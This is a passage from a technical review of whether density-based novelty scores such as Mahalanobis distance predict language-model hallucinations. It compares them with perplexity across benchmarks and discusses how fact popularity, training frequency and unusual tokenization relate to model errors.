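Vashurin and colleagues removed the difference in origin by fitting and testing the density scores on the same dataset. They tested Stable LM 2 12B and Mistral 7B, two openly available models with roughly 12 and 7 billion parameters, on four datasets. TriviaQA contains trivia questions that the model must answer from memory. CoQA contains questions about a passage supplied to the model, so many errors there are misreadings. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and GSM8k contains arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. For each dataset, they fitted the scores on 1,000 training examples and tested them on up to 2,000 other questions, or 100 per subject for MMLU. They used the decoder's embeddings, averaged over the answer.

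The table gives PRRs, with Stable LM first and Mistral second. Robust density estimation (RDE) is a variant of MD that compresses the embeddings to fewer dimensions and then estimates their spread in a way that outliers can't easily distort. The last row combines the ranks from perplexity and MD.

| Score | TriviaQA | CoQA | MMLU | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD | −0.14 / −0.14 | −0.03 / −0.04 | −0.02 / −0.04 | 0.29 / 0.38 |
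| RMD | −0.14 / −0.14 | 0.00 / −0.05 | −0.13 / −0.11 | 0.29 / 0.39 |
| RDE | −0.04 / −0.04 | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.14 / 0.23 | 0.30 / 0.36 |
| Sequence probability | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.33 | 0.52 / 0.47 | 0.35 / 0.47 |
| Perplexity | 0.55 / 0.64 | 0.24 / 0.29 | 0.41 / 0.47 | 0.43 / 0.31 |
| Perplexity with MD | 0.55 / 0.64 | 0.24 / 0.28 | 0.41 / 0.47 | 0.50 / 0.48 |

These PRRs are calculated by discarding up to half the answers. *ReDAct* (2026), a study of when AI agents should hand a decision to a larger model, uses the same limit so that heavy discarding can't artificially inflate quality. Agnimo and colleagues go on to discard all the answers, so their PRRs aren't directly comparable with these.

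On TriviaQA, MD's PRR is negative for both models, meaning that discarding the answers with the highest density scores left a worse set than discarding answers at random. Suppose, for illustration, that every answer was simply right or wrong and that Mistral got 74 percent right, in line with its average AlignScore of 0.74. If answers were discarded in stages until half were gone, the share of right answers among those left, averaged over the stages, would be 74 percent with random discarding and about 93 percent with perfect discarding. It would be about 71 percent with MD, whose PRR is −0.14, and about 86 percent with sequence probability, which has a PRR of 0.63 and takes even less compute.

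Reversing the score, so that an answer's novelty counts as a sign that it is correct, would give a weak score at best, and the theory behind density scores offers no reason to expect the reversal to hold elsewhere. RDE's PRR of −0.04 suggests that the negative result depends partly on how the distance is computed.

The sign might be explained by how common the answers are, though this is conjecture. A model that lacks the right answer may default to a common name, whose embedding lies near the centre of the reference set, while a correct answer may be a rare, specific name that lies further out. T5's defaulting to frequent tokens on Russian input is an extreme case of the same behaviour. Testing the explanation on TriviaQA would require comparing how common the right and wrong answers were.

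On CoQA and MMLU, MD scored close to zero, which means it did about as well as random discarding. RMD had improved on MD in the BBC experiment, but it was no better than MD on TriviaQA and worse on MMLU. A broad background set helps little when every question comes from the same dataset as the reference set.

### The arithmetic exception

All three density scores did much better on GSM8k, with PRRs between 0.29 and 0.39. They still did worse than sequence probability, but they contained information that perplexity lacked. Combining MD with perplexity raised perplexity's PRR on GSM8k from 0.43 to 0.50 for Stable LM, the best result of any score tested on that dataset, and from 0.31 to 0.48 for Mistral. The combination changed almost nothing on the other three datasets.

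Vashurin and colleagues don't explain the exception. Their results are evidence against one obvious explanation, that MD does better when the model makes more errors for it to detect. Stable LM got 57 percent of the MMLU questions and 55 percent of the GSM8k problems right, but MD's PRR was −0.02 on MMLU and 0.29 on GSM8k.

Length is a better candidate. The reference solutions in GSM8k average 129 tokens, against three or four for the answers in the other datasets. An average across a hundred tokens depends less on any single word, so it may represent the answer more stably. A long solution also contains more steps, each of which can go wrong. If harder problems call for longer solutions and long solutions have unusual embeddings, MD could work on GSM8k simply because it indirectly measures length.

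Agnimo and colleagues found that response length alone strongly predicted hallucinations when Meta's Llama 2 13B worked from supplied documents. Hallucinations appeared in 27 percent of the shortest fifth of its responses, compared with 85 percent of the longest fifth. Token count had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any uncertainty score tested on those responses. But when the same researchers asked models to write long articles from memory, the AUROC of token count averaged 0.49 across three models, which is about chance, so longer outputs aren't always worse. Vashurin and colleagues didn't include token count among their scores.

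Their table allows an indirect check on whether solution length explains MD's results on GSM8k. Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so it tends to fall as an answer gets longer, while perplexity averages over the tokens and removes most of that effect. If long solutions were usually the wrong ones, sequence probability should score higher than perplexity. It did for Mistral (0.47 against 0.31) but not for Stable LM (0.35 against 0.43). MD worked for both models, so length probably isn't the whole explanation. Long answers also aren't enough to make density scores work, because MD's PRR was negative for the longest outputs when Vashurin and colleagues pooled all their tasks.

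The remaining explanations are conjecture. The first is that the problems in the two datasets vary in different ways. GSM8k problems share a style and test much the same skill, so they may differ mainly in how many steps they take and how awkward those steps are. TriviaQA questions differ mostly by topic, and an unusual topic is not necessarily hard. The leading directions of variation in the embeddings could then reflect difficulty in GSM8k and subject matter in TriviaQA.

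The text of a failed solution may also be unusual, even when the question is not. The two models had not been trained to follow instructions and worked from five solved examples in the prompt, so they might stray from the problem, repeat a line or never reach a final number. MD would then mostly be detecting garbled output rather than novel questions, much as the output RMD may have done for the BBC summarizer. If so, MD should do badly on solutions that are neatly laid out but contain a single arithmetic error.

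A third possibility is that arithmetic is systematic in Kalai and Vempala's sense, while most trivia is arbitrary. Distance from familiar problems should then predict errors on GSM8k but do little to predict them on TriviaQA. The results fit this account well, but the two datasets also differ in answer length, format and error rate, and one arithmetic dataset isn't enough to separate these causes. An experimenter could first compare solutions of equal length, then problems with the same number of steps.

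### Was the Gaussian badly fitted?

Defenders of density scores can reply that the benchmark tested a poor version of the idea, because a thousand examples are very few, a single Gaussian may have the wrong shape, and averaging the decoder's embeddings may destroy the useful information.

The complaint about the number of reference texts is serious for Mistral, whose embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, because a thousand points can vary around their average in at most 999 independent directions. In the other directions, MD depends on whatever correction the software applies, not on the reference texts.

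RDE partly tests both this complaint and the one about shape. It compresses the embeddings, which leaves fewer variances to estimate. Agnimo and colleagues describe the compression as nonlinear and meant to handle embeddings that don't form the oval cloud a Gaussian assumes. Vashurin and colleagues found that RDE improved on MD on MMLU, where the PRR rose from −0.02 to 0.14 for Stable LM and from −0.04 to 0.23 for Mistral, so some of MD's failure there probably came from the fit. On TriviaQA, however, RDE only raised the PRR from −0.14 to −0.04, and its best result on MMLU was less than half that of sequence probability. RDE still describes the compressed embeddings with one centre, so neither result rules out that several clusters would work better.

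Vazhentsev and colleagues had already compared several ways of reducing a text to one vector. For T5 on RuBQ, averaging the last layer worked better than taking each dimension's maximum over the tokens or blending all the layers. The choice between encoder and decoder mattered more. On scrambled questions, the AUROC was 0.95 with the encoder's embeddings and 0.65 with the decoder's. This partly supports the complaint, because Stable LM and Mistral have only a decoder and the benchmark averaged over their answers. Averaging over the question's tokens would have tested more directly whether unfamiliar questions lead to errors. But the T5 comparison measured how well each embedding identified where a question came from, so it doesn't show which embedding is best for detecting false answers. Later methods that measure distance token by token avoid the averaging, but they also use information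 about which answers were correct, so they don't isolate the effect of averaging.

Agnimo and colleagues fitted their density scores in much the same way in 2026, so the scores' poor results repeat the finding on new material but don't test the objection. MD was among the five worst methods in ten of their twelve combinations of model and dataset. Each dataset was paired with three models, so MD was among the five worst at least once on every dataset, including one of short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia. RDE was among the five worst in seven of the twelve, which again suggests a modest benefit from a better fit. Agnimo and colleagues say the training data, the background set, the choice of layer and the compression of the embeddings might affect the result, but they didn't vary any of these.

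They examined the code of the software library that both benchmarks rely on and found that the version they used takes the square root of each distance before subtracting one from the other. This doesn't affect rankings by MD alone, since square roots preserve order, but it can reverse a ranking by RMD. Suppose one answer has squared distances of 100 and 81, and another has 16 and 4. Subtracting the squares gives 19 and 12, so the first answer counts as more novel, but subtracting the roots gives 1 and 2, so the second does. It is unknown how often such reversals happened in practice, but they could not have affected MD, which did just as badly.

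Even a perfectly fitted Gaussian would not fix a more basic problem with the reference set. On the short factual questions from Wikipedia, between 86 and 93 percent of each model's attempted answers were wrong. The answers behind the reference set came from the same kind of question, so they were probably wrong about as often. If so, most of the embeddings that defined "familiar" belonged to false answers, and an answer near the centre would look like a typical mistake.

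*Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a different measure of density, based on how close a model's sampled answers are to one another. Correct answers lay in the denser regions when fewer than half of the samples were hallucinations, but hallucinations lay there when more than three quarters were. This can't explain the negative PRR on TriviaQA, since both models answered most of those questions well, but it shows that a dense region is a sign of correctness only when most of the answers in it are correct.

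The most informative check would fit a single Gaussian to TriviaQA, confirm that it separates TriviaQA questions from exam questions or questions in Russian, and then test whether it ranks true TriviaQA answers above false ones. If it passed the first test but failed the second, a poor fit would be unlikely to explain the failure. Vashurin and colleagues ran only the second test, and Vazhentsev and colleagues ran only the first, on a different model.

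Such a check would be especially useful on newer models. Density scores require embeddings, which companies that sell a model as an online service often withhold. Vashurin and colleagues included OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in their benchmark but could apply only scores computed from its text. Agnimo and colleagues propose testing larger and more recent models next. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes on trivia, but those that remain may be harder to recognize from the kind of question asked, so neither benchmark shows how well density scores would work on such a model.

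## Ordinary questions answered wrongly

The questions "In what city was the poet Dante born?" and "In what city was the poet Cecco Angiolieri born?" differ only in the name, and the two poets were Tuscan contemporaries. The training text of a large language model probably mentions Dante's birth in Florence thousands of times and Angiolieri's in Siena far less often, so the model is more likely to get the second question wrong. But a score that measures how unusual a question looks has little besides the name to distinguish the two.

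### How far a name moves the average

Suppose that each question has n tokens, that the name takes up k of them, and that changing the name leaves the vectors of the other tokens alone. The averaged embeddings of questions A and B then differ by

z_B − z_A = (k/n)(v_B − v_A),

where v_A and v_B are the average vectors of the two names. If the name takes up two tokens out of ten, the average moves only a fifth as far as the names lie apart.

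Whether a density score detects such a shift depends on how much the reference questions vary. A shift from the centre of the reference set by one standard deviation along one direction raises the MD by 1. But if Mistral 7B's 4,096-dimensional embeddings follow the fitted Gaussian, the MD of an ordinary question averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), or about 90. A rise of 1 is too small to detect against that variation. To add 90, the name would have to shift the question's embedding by about 9.5 standard deviations along that direction.

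Real names can have a larger effect than this. A new name also changes the vectors of the tokens around it (in a decoder, only those that follow). Tokenizers tend to split rare names into more tokens, which gives these names more weight in the average. If the reference questions all share one template and differ only in their names, the variance of the reference set shrinks by (k/n)², the same factor as the squared shift, so the MD reflects the full novelty of the name. This last case doesn't apply to the trivia benchmarks, whose questions also differ in topic and wording.

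### Fame, frequency and accuracy

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a dataset that is almost ideal for isolating the effect of the name in a question. It has about 14,000 questions covering 16 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. Each kind has a handwritten template, filled with names from the database Wikidata, so questions of one kind differ only in the name. The researchers measured fame by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page.

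For a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, the logarithm of a subject's popularity had a correlation of roughly 0.4 with whether the answer was right. The model answered 35 percent of all the questions correctly, but only 19 percent of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. Size made little difference on these, as GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters answered 15 and 16 percent correctly. GPT-3's two scores imply that it got about 41 percent of the other 10,000 or so questions right, so most of its answers about better-known subjects were also wrong.

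Obscurity also had little effect on accuracy for some kinds of fact. Accuracy was high on questions about which country something belonged to, and showed no trend with popularity. Mallen and colleagues suggest that models use clues in the name, and that where few answers are possible they often give the most common one, such as red for a colour. Treating a rare name as a sign of error would produce false alarms on questions of this kind.

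A subject can be famous even when a particular fact about it is rarely mentioned. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) therefore counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. On TriviaQA, the accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25 percent for questions with about 10 such documents to more than 55 percent for those with about 10,000.

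They also counted the documents that mention only the subject, or only the answer. Both counts correlated with accuracy overall, but not measurably among questions whose subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times in the training text. A model can therefore fail on an obscure fact about a famous person even when nothing in the question is rare.

To test whether the missing documents caused the errors, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of TriviaQA questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those with few, which the first model already answered poorly. Both models got the same questions, so the wording can't explain the drop. The rare facts weren't inherently harder, either. On another dataset, people who could see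 the background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents.

Later work supports using page views to estimate how often a name appears in training data. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted names in the public training data of the model OLMo and found that the counts correlated strongly with popularity on Wikipedia.

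Much stronger models also do worse on less famous subjects, though not always by making false statements. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) scored the accuracy of longer texts, and GPT-5 got between 0.74 and 0.88 on popular subjects but between 0.50 and 0.63 on rare ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured recall, the share of known facts about a subject that a model stated, and precision, the share of its statements that were right. From the least to the most popular of three groups of subjects, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.24 to 0.39, while its precision rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. It mostly left out facts about obscure subjects instead of inventing them. DeepSeek V3.2's precision rose more, from 0.51 to 0.63. How well novelty predicts errors therefore also depends on whether a model leaves out facts it doesn't know.

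### Popular answers in the wrong place

A question about a fact involves three frequencies: how common the subject is, how common the answer is, and how often they appear together. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) compared all three using questions about film directors, song performers and basketball players' birthplaces. It measured how common a subject or answer is by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it, and how often the two appear together by the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both.

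These measures overlap because famous films have more articles about them and often have famous directors. Ni and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations. For each measure, they converted it and accuracy to ranks, removed the part of both that the other two measures could explain, and correlated what was left. The table gives the results for the three models tested on all three datasets, in the order Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and ChatGPT (a 2023 version).

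| Questions | Co-occurrence | Popularity of the subject | Popularity of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film directors | 0.216 / 0.323 / 0.083 | 0.196 / 0.287 / 0.094 | −0.019 / −0.039 / −0.026 |
| Song performers | 0.391 / 0.345 / 0.264 | 0.102 / 0.220 / 0.010 | −0.001 / 0.078 / 0.186 |
| Players' birthplaces | 0.139 / 0.073 / 0.245 | 0.080 / 0.000 / 0.219 | 0.259 / 0.321 / 0.175 |

For songs, co-occurrence was clearly the best predictor of accuracy. For films, the subject's popularity was nearly as good, and slightly better for ChatGPT. For birthplaces, the two smaller models' accuracy depended mostly on whether the right answer was a well-known city, perhaps because players and their birthplaces rarely appear together in Wikipedia.

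A score computed from the question alone can reflect only the popularity of the subject. With the other two measures held constant, the subject's popularity had a partial correlation of 0.010 with ChatGPT's accuracy on songs and 0.000 with Qwen2's accuracy on birthplaces. These figures understate how well such a score could predict accuracy, because popularity is correlated with co-occurrence. A score that reflects a film's popularity, for example, would also partly reflect how often the film is mentioned with its director.

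Ni and colleagues also compared the popularity of the models' wrong answers with that of the right ones. Among the five models other than ChatGPT, the wrong answer was more popular in 48 to 64 percent of errors about films, 44 to 60 percent of those about songs and 69 to 79 percent of those about birthplaces. Wrong answers drawn at random from the right answers to other questions would be more popular about half the time, so only the birthplaces show a strong bias toward popular answers. ChatGPT often repeated the same wrong birthplaces, and the number of different cities it named was only 13 percent of the number of errors. By contrast, its wrong answers about films typically named an obscure person, with a median of 5 language editions against 21 for the real director.

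Ni and colleagues also compared all of a model's right answers with all its wrong ones, and found that the right answers had the higher median popularity in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was ChatGPT on birthplaces. Right answers can be more popular overall even when wrong answers are better known than the correct ones they displace, because models mostly succeed on questions with popular answers. If TriviaQA resembles these datasets, the conjecture that density scores did worse than chance there because wrong answers tend to be common names and right ones rare is probably mistaken.

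The evidence so far is correlational because the training data of most of these models are private. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) controlled the training data instead. They studied pairs of statements that share most of their words but end differently. In one of their examples, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea answered Kim Jong Un, apparently because "North Korea" outweighed "singer".

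In their notation, a common group of m statements and a rarer group of n statements share a run of tokens, but each group has its own distinguishing tokens and correct output. Relative popularity is P = m/n. The error rate HR is the probability that the model gives the common group's output for an input from the rarer group, and the recall rate RR is the probability that it gives that output for an input from the common group. The relative hallucination rate is R = HR/RR.

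To measure how R depends on P, the researchers trained models from scratch on sequences of tokens sampled from a vocabulary, so that they knew exactly how often each pattern occurred and the data contained no false statements. They set P to 2, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100, and found that

R(P) = α log(P / P_c),

where α and P_c are constants fitted to the results. Going from a ratio of 5 to 50 therefore raises R by the same amount as going from 10 to 100. The line can hold only over a limited range, because it gives a negative rate when P is below P_c.

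They found the same logarithmic relationship for model size, with larger models showing more overshadowing. They also found it for relative length, L, which is the total length of the input divided by the length of the part that distinguishes the rare statement. In the equation for the averaged embedding above, L is n/k. As the shared wording grows, R rises with the logarithm of L, while the distance that the distinguishing tokens move the average shrinks in proportion to 1/L. An input therefore becomes more prone to this kind of error as its average embedding moves closer to that of the common statements. A density score assumes the opposite, although the experiment used artificial sequences and did not measure density.

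### Facts seen once in training

Kalai and colleagues show that rare facts set a minimum error rate, which explains why some of these errors would occur even with perfect training data. Their central quantity is the singleton rate, the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. Suppose a training set has ten statements of birthdays: five of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's and one each for two obscure people. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20 percent.

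The mathematician Alan Turing showed that this fraction estimates the chance that the next example will be new. Here, roughly one in five further birthday statements should be about someone who has not appeared before. A model can only guess that person's birthday, and a random date would be wrong 364 times out of 365. The two people who appear once therefore mainly indicate how many others are missing, and the model may well have memorized the birthdays of those two.

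For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here err is the rate at which the model gives wrong answers, |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures miscalibration. With sr at 20 percent, δ at zero and 100 million training examples, the two middle terms are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the model must err on at least 18 percent of questions. With a million examples, the second of these terms grows to nearly 12 points and the minimum error rate falls below 8 percent. With 10,000, the bound no longer guarantees any errors. The minimum is therefore close to 20 percent only for very large training sets. For those sets, 20 percent is also nearly the best achievable rate, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method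 whose error rate is at most slightly above sr.

The theorem assumes that each question has a single correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, so no pattern connects them. It also assumes that each answer can be written in only one way, that the training data contain only true answers and admissions of ignorance, and that questions arrive with the same frequencies as in training. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where real data violate these assumptions, for example when the training text contains falsehoods.

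The bound also depends on δ being small. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but its δ would be large because the training text does state birthdays. Kalai and colleagues argue that initial training keeps δ small, since a model could otherwise improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can increase δ by teaching a model to decline, so the bound doesn't apply to finished chatbots. They think most chatbots don't decline often enough, because the usual tests give no points for admitting ignorance.

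Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, start from Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the theory, in which true statements are a tiny share of all possible statements, and every statement absent from the training data is equally likely to be true. They show that under these assumptions, a model that gives substantial probability to statements outside its training data will very probably produce falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone doesn't remove the problem as long as the model continues to produce new statements.

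None of these results requires an unusual input. Kalai and colleagues assume no distribution shift, and the framework that Das and Srivastava use doesn't include prompts. Kalai and colleagues discuss distribution shift as a separate source of error, using the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. A density score is better suited to predicting errors of that kind than errors about missing birthdays.

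### Facts that a model can state when asked differently

The strongest recent models make many errors about facts they have encoded. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave each model the passage leading up to a fact and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable responses to either task were right. They then asked for the fact without the passage, in four different questions, and counted it as known only if the model usually answered all four correctly.

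GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded between 95 and 98 percent of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when answering without reasoning first. A page's popularity affected recall much more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least-viewed fifth. It could recall 84.6 percent of the encoded facts from the most-viewed pages, but only 63.3 percent of those from the least-viewed pages.

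This changes the explanation of the older results. Kandpal and colleagues thought small models lacked room for rare facts, and estimated that models might need a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about them well. The facts in the newer test come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training, so they are less obscure than many of the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' argument. But when a model has stored a fact and has trouble recalling it, letting it reason first can help. Reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and by 11.3 for popular ones.

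Recall also depended on the direction of the question. A model might correctly answer where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74 percent when the question reversed that order. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the models could still recognize the connection.

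Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that recall gets worse as a question departs from how the fact appeared in training. That resembles the reasoning behind density scores, but the effect is too small to identify individual errors reliably. If half of GPT-5's questions were reversed, a score that perfectly identified the reversed ones would predict errors with an AUROC of only 0.57. Simply rewording a question had no significant effect on overall performance in any of 104 comparisons.

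For individual facts in older models, wording did matter. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) put the same facts to Llama 2 7B in several forms. The model correctly completed a sentence about the mathematician Isaac Barrow's field of expertise, but when asked directly for his professional field, it replied that this was unclear from the biographical information provided. They count evasive replies like this as hallucinations, but just over half of a sample of the model's errors named something wrong. Errors of this kind were only weakly related to how often people looked up the subject on Wikipedia. Since both versions of a question contain the same name, the name's rarity can't explain why the model answers only one correctly.

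A model's confidence does not always reveal these failures either. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports models making errors with high certainty on questions they could answer correctly. *HACK* (2025) separates such errors from ignorance by checking that a model consistently answers a direct question correctly, then testing whether an equivalent prompt produces a wrong answer.

One explanation is that associations compete, much as in the overshadowing experiments. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt asking which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. but had no association with the act All-Stars. The second condition rules out Clapton, but the model chose him, possibly because its training text linked him more strongly with Warner Bros.

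Tong and colleagues tested the role of frequency by further training three models on facts about 50 pairs of invented people. The two people in each pair shared a fact, and the researchers varied how often it appeared with one of them. The models' preferences shifted toward the association that appeared more often in training. As the imbalance went from none to its maximum, the shift on the researchers' scale rose from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral 3, but only from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama 3.2. Frequency therefore had a causal effect, but its strength varied greatly between models.

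Token probabilities suggest that models often get common and rare facts wrong in different ways. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined wrong answers to which models gave a probability of at least 95 percent, and ranked the right answer's first token among all possible first tokens. For Mistral 7B, the median rank was 6 on TriviaQA, where most facts are common, and 42 on PopQA. In more than a third of the PopQA errors, the right token was not in the top hundred. Near misses on common facts are harder for a density score to detect, because the subject is well known and the model often ranks the right answer near the top.

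### How much a rare name could reveal

The best argument for density scores is that rare facts and rare names often go together. Angiolieri's name is rarer than Dante's, and so is the text that states his birthplace. Even if the score responds only to the name, it might still flag the questions that a model is more likely to answer wrongly. Models also have internal features that mark unknown names, so the embeddings may contain the relevant information.

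Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested whether rare wording predicts errors. They counted how often phrases from each question occurred in 1.3 trillion tokens of the public training text for RedPajama, a model family. On trivia and similar questions that the model had to answer from memory, the counts predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.6. On questions about a supplied passage, they found no measurable relationship. Rare wording therefore predicts errors only weakly. The study measured the novelty of the wording, and novelty in embedding space could in principle capture more.

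The PopQA results allow a rough estimate of how closely a density score would have to track fame. If novelty is related to errors only through the obscurity of the subject, and the relationships are linear, then

corr(novelty, error) = corr(novelty, obscurity) × corr(obscurity, error).

For GPT-3, the last correlation was about 0.4. The next table converts the product into an AUROC for errors, assuming that 35 percent of answers are right, as with GPT-3, and that the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal variance.

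| Correlation of novelty with obscurity | Correlation of novelty with error | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.74 |

To reach an AUROC of 0.70, the score would need a correlation of about 0.83 with the logarithm of the subject's obscurity. A correlation that high seems unlikely for an average over all the tokens of varied questions. Even a perfect measure of obscurity would reach an AUROC of only about 0.74.

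The limit may be lower for newer models. Gemini 3 Pro's recall rates imply that a score that perfectly separated the most popular fifth of pages from the least popular fifth would predict failures to recall an encoded fact with an AUROC of 0.64. This comparison leaves out the three fifths in between, where pages differ less in popularity. When the model reasons before answering, it fails less often, but a larger share of its failures involve rare facts, so the AUROC rises slightly to 0.67.

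A novelty score is more useful if it adds information to the model's own confidence. Ni and colleagues tested this using actual popularity instead of an embedding distance. They classified answers as right or wrong by setting a threshold on each measure, and they balanced the samples wherever one kind of answer was much more common. Averaged over their models and datasets, the subject's popularity classified 64.5 percent of answers correctly, the average probability of the answer's tokens classified 77.1 percent, and the two combined classified 77.9 percent. The combined figure rose to 82.6 percent when they replaced the subject's popularity with the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the model's answer. Most of the additional information therefore came from the pairing of subject and answer, which can't be measured from the question alone.

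Density scores would be most likely to predict errors in an experiment that used a single PopQA template, because differences in wording would not obscure differences between the names. A researcher could fit the Gaussian to questions about famous subjects and test it on a mixture of famous and obscure ones. If the score ranked errors well, the researcher would then need to compare only subjects of similar popularity to check whether the score reflected anything besides fame.

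## Unusual prompts answered correctly

A density score can also mislead by flagging inputs that a model handles well. In December 2022, *Rainproof* tested for this in translation. The researchers gave two kinds of unfamiliar text to open translation models from the University of Helsinki, each built to translate one language into English. In a domain shift, the text was in the expected language but came from medical documents or parliamentary debates instead of news or everyday sentences. In a language shift, the text was in the wrong language, such as Catalan for a model built for Spanish. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the words and phrases it shares with a human translation.

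### Filters that discard good translations

The researchers discarded every input whose MD was above a threshold, which they set so that about four in five familiar inputs would pass. Under domain shift, this removed 62.7 percent of the unfamiliar inputs. The average BLEU for unfamiliar inputs went from 43.3 to 43.1 after filtering, but it should have risen if novelty had predicted poor translations. For familiar and unfamiliar inputs together, the average fell from 46.2 to 45.4, even though the filter had discarded more than a third of the texts.

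MD was better at detecting a shift that did not harm translation than one that did. It separated German medical documents from familiar news with an AUROC of 0.89, even though their translations had a BLEU of 52.2, against 34.1 for the news. It detected Spanish parliamentary debates with an AUROC of only 0.66, even though their translations had a BLEU of 33.2, against 59.6 for everyday sentences.

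BLEU isn't fully comparable between types of text, because formulaic documents are easier to match word for word. The medical documents may also have resembled some of the German model's training data, in which case they were novel only relative to the reference set. Ren and colleagues' density score did at least rank legal texts as familiar when their model translated them well.

The researchers attribute part of MD's weakness to fitting a single Gaussian to embeddings that form several clusters. But a better fit would not have kept MD from flagging the German medical translations, because those documents did differ from news. One of the paper's own scores, which uses no Gaussian, had the same problem. It averages the model's probability distributions over the next token and measures the distance from this average to the closest one among the reference texts. Filtering with this score removed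 63.1 percent of the inputs from new domains, and BLEU on the remaining inputs was 37.4, down from 43.3 before filtering.

Discarding inputs by perplexity worked much better, raising overall BLEU under domain shift from 46.2 to 50.9 while removing only 21.1 percent of the inputs. However, the researchers had given the model extra training for this comparison.

### Strange tokens and misspelled words

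General-purpose models can handle much stranger input than a medical leaflet. A tokenizer normally splits a given word into the same tokens every time. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead split prompts at random places or into single characters. The wording stayed the same, but the models received sequences of tokens unlike any in their training. The next table gives the percentage of TriviaQA questions that three models answered correctly. All three were instruction-tuned, meaning they had been trained further to respond to requests.

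| Model | Normal tokens | Random cuts | Single characters | Best AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.0 | 69.0 | 66.2 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.6 | 66.8 | 63.0 | 0.58 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 70.0 | 47.8 | 35.2 | 0.67 |

The last column is calculated from these accuracies. It assumes that half the questions are split into normal tokens and half into single characters, and that a score separates the two halves perfectly but carries no other information. Such a score would be almost useless for finding Qwen's wrong answers, because Qwen answers nearly as many questions correctly when they are split into characters as when they are tokenized normally. The score would be somewhat useful for OLMo.

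When text was split into single characters, Qwen kept 90.8 percent of its normal performance averaged over 20 benchmarks, Llama 79.4 percent and OLMo 62.0 percent. Performance generally fell as the text was split more finely. The loss also depended on the task. On Winograd puzzles, which ask what a pronoun refers to, even Qwen dropped from 72.4 to 45.8 percent. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that tolerance of unusual splits also depends on the language.

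Llama did better on some tasks when its input was split into tokens in an unfamiliar way. Its tokenizer groups the digits of a number in threes from the left, so that 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do, Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5 to 70.2 percent. Giving it computer code as single characters raised its accuracy at identifying what the code does from 68.6 to 82.9 percent. A score that rated these inputs as riskier because they were new to the model would have wrongly predicted more errors.

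Ordinary typing mistakes do less damage. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed accents or apostrophes from French questions in seven kinds of task, or added keyboard typos, altering up to about 10 percent of the words. The accuracy of Qwen3 32B fell from 80.65 to 79.97 percent, and the six models tested lost between 0.63 and 1.79 percentage points. Typos lowered accuracy more than missing accents or apostrophes did. The models chose from listed answers, and most of the tasks tested reading or judgement, so a misspelled name in a trivia question might do more harm.

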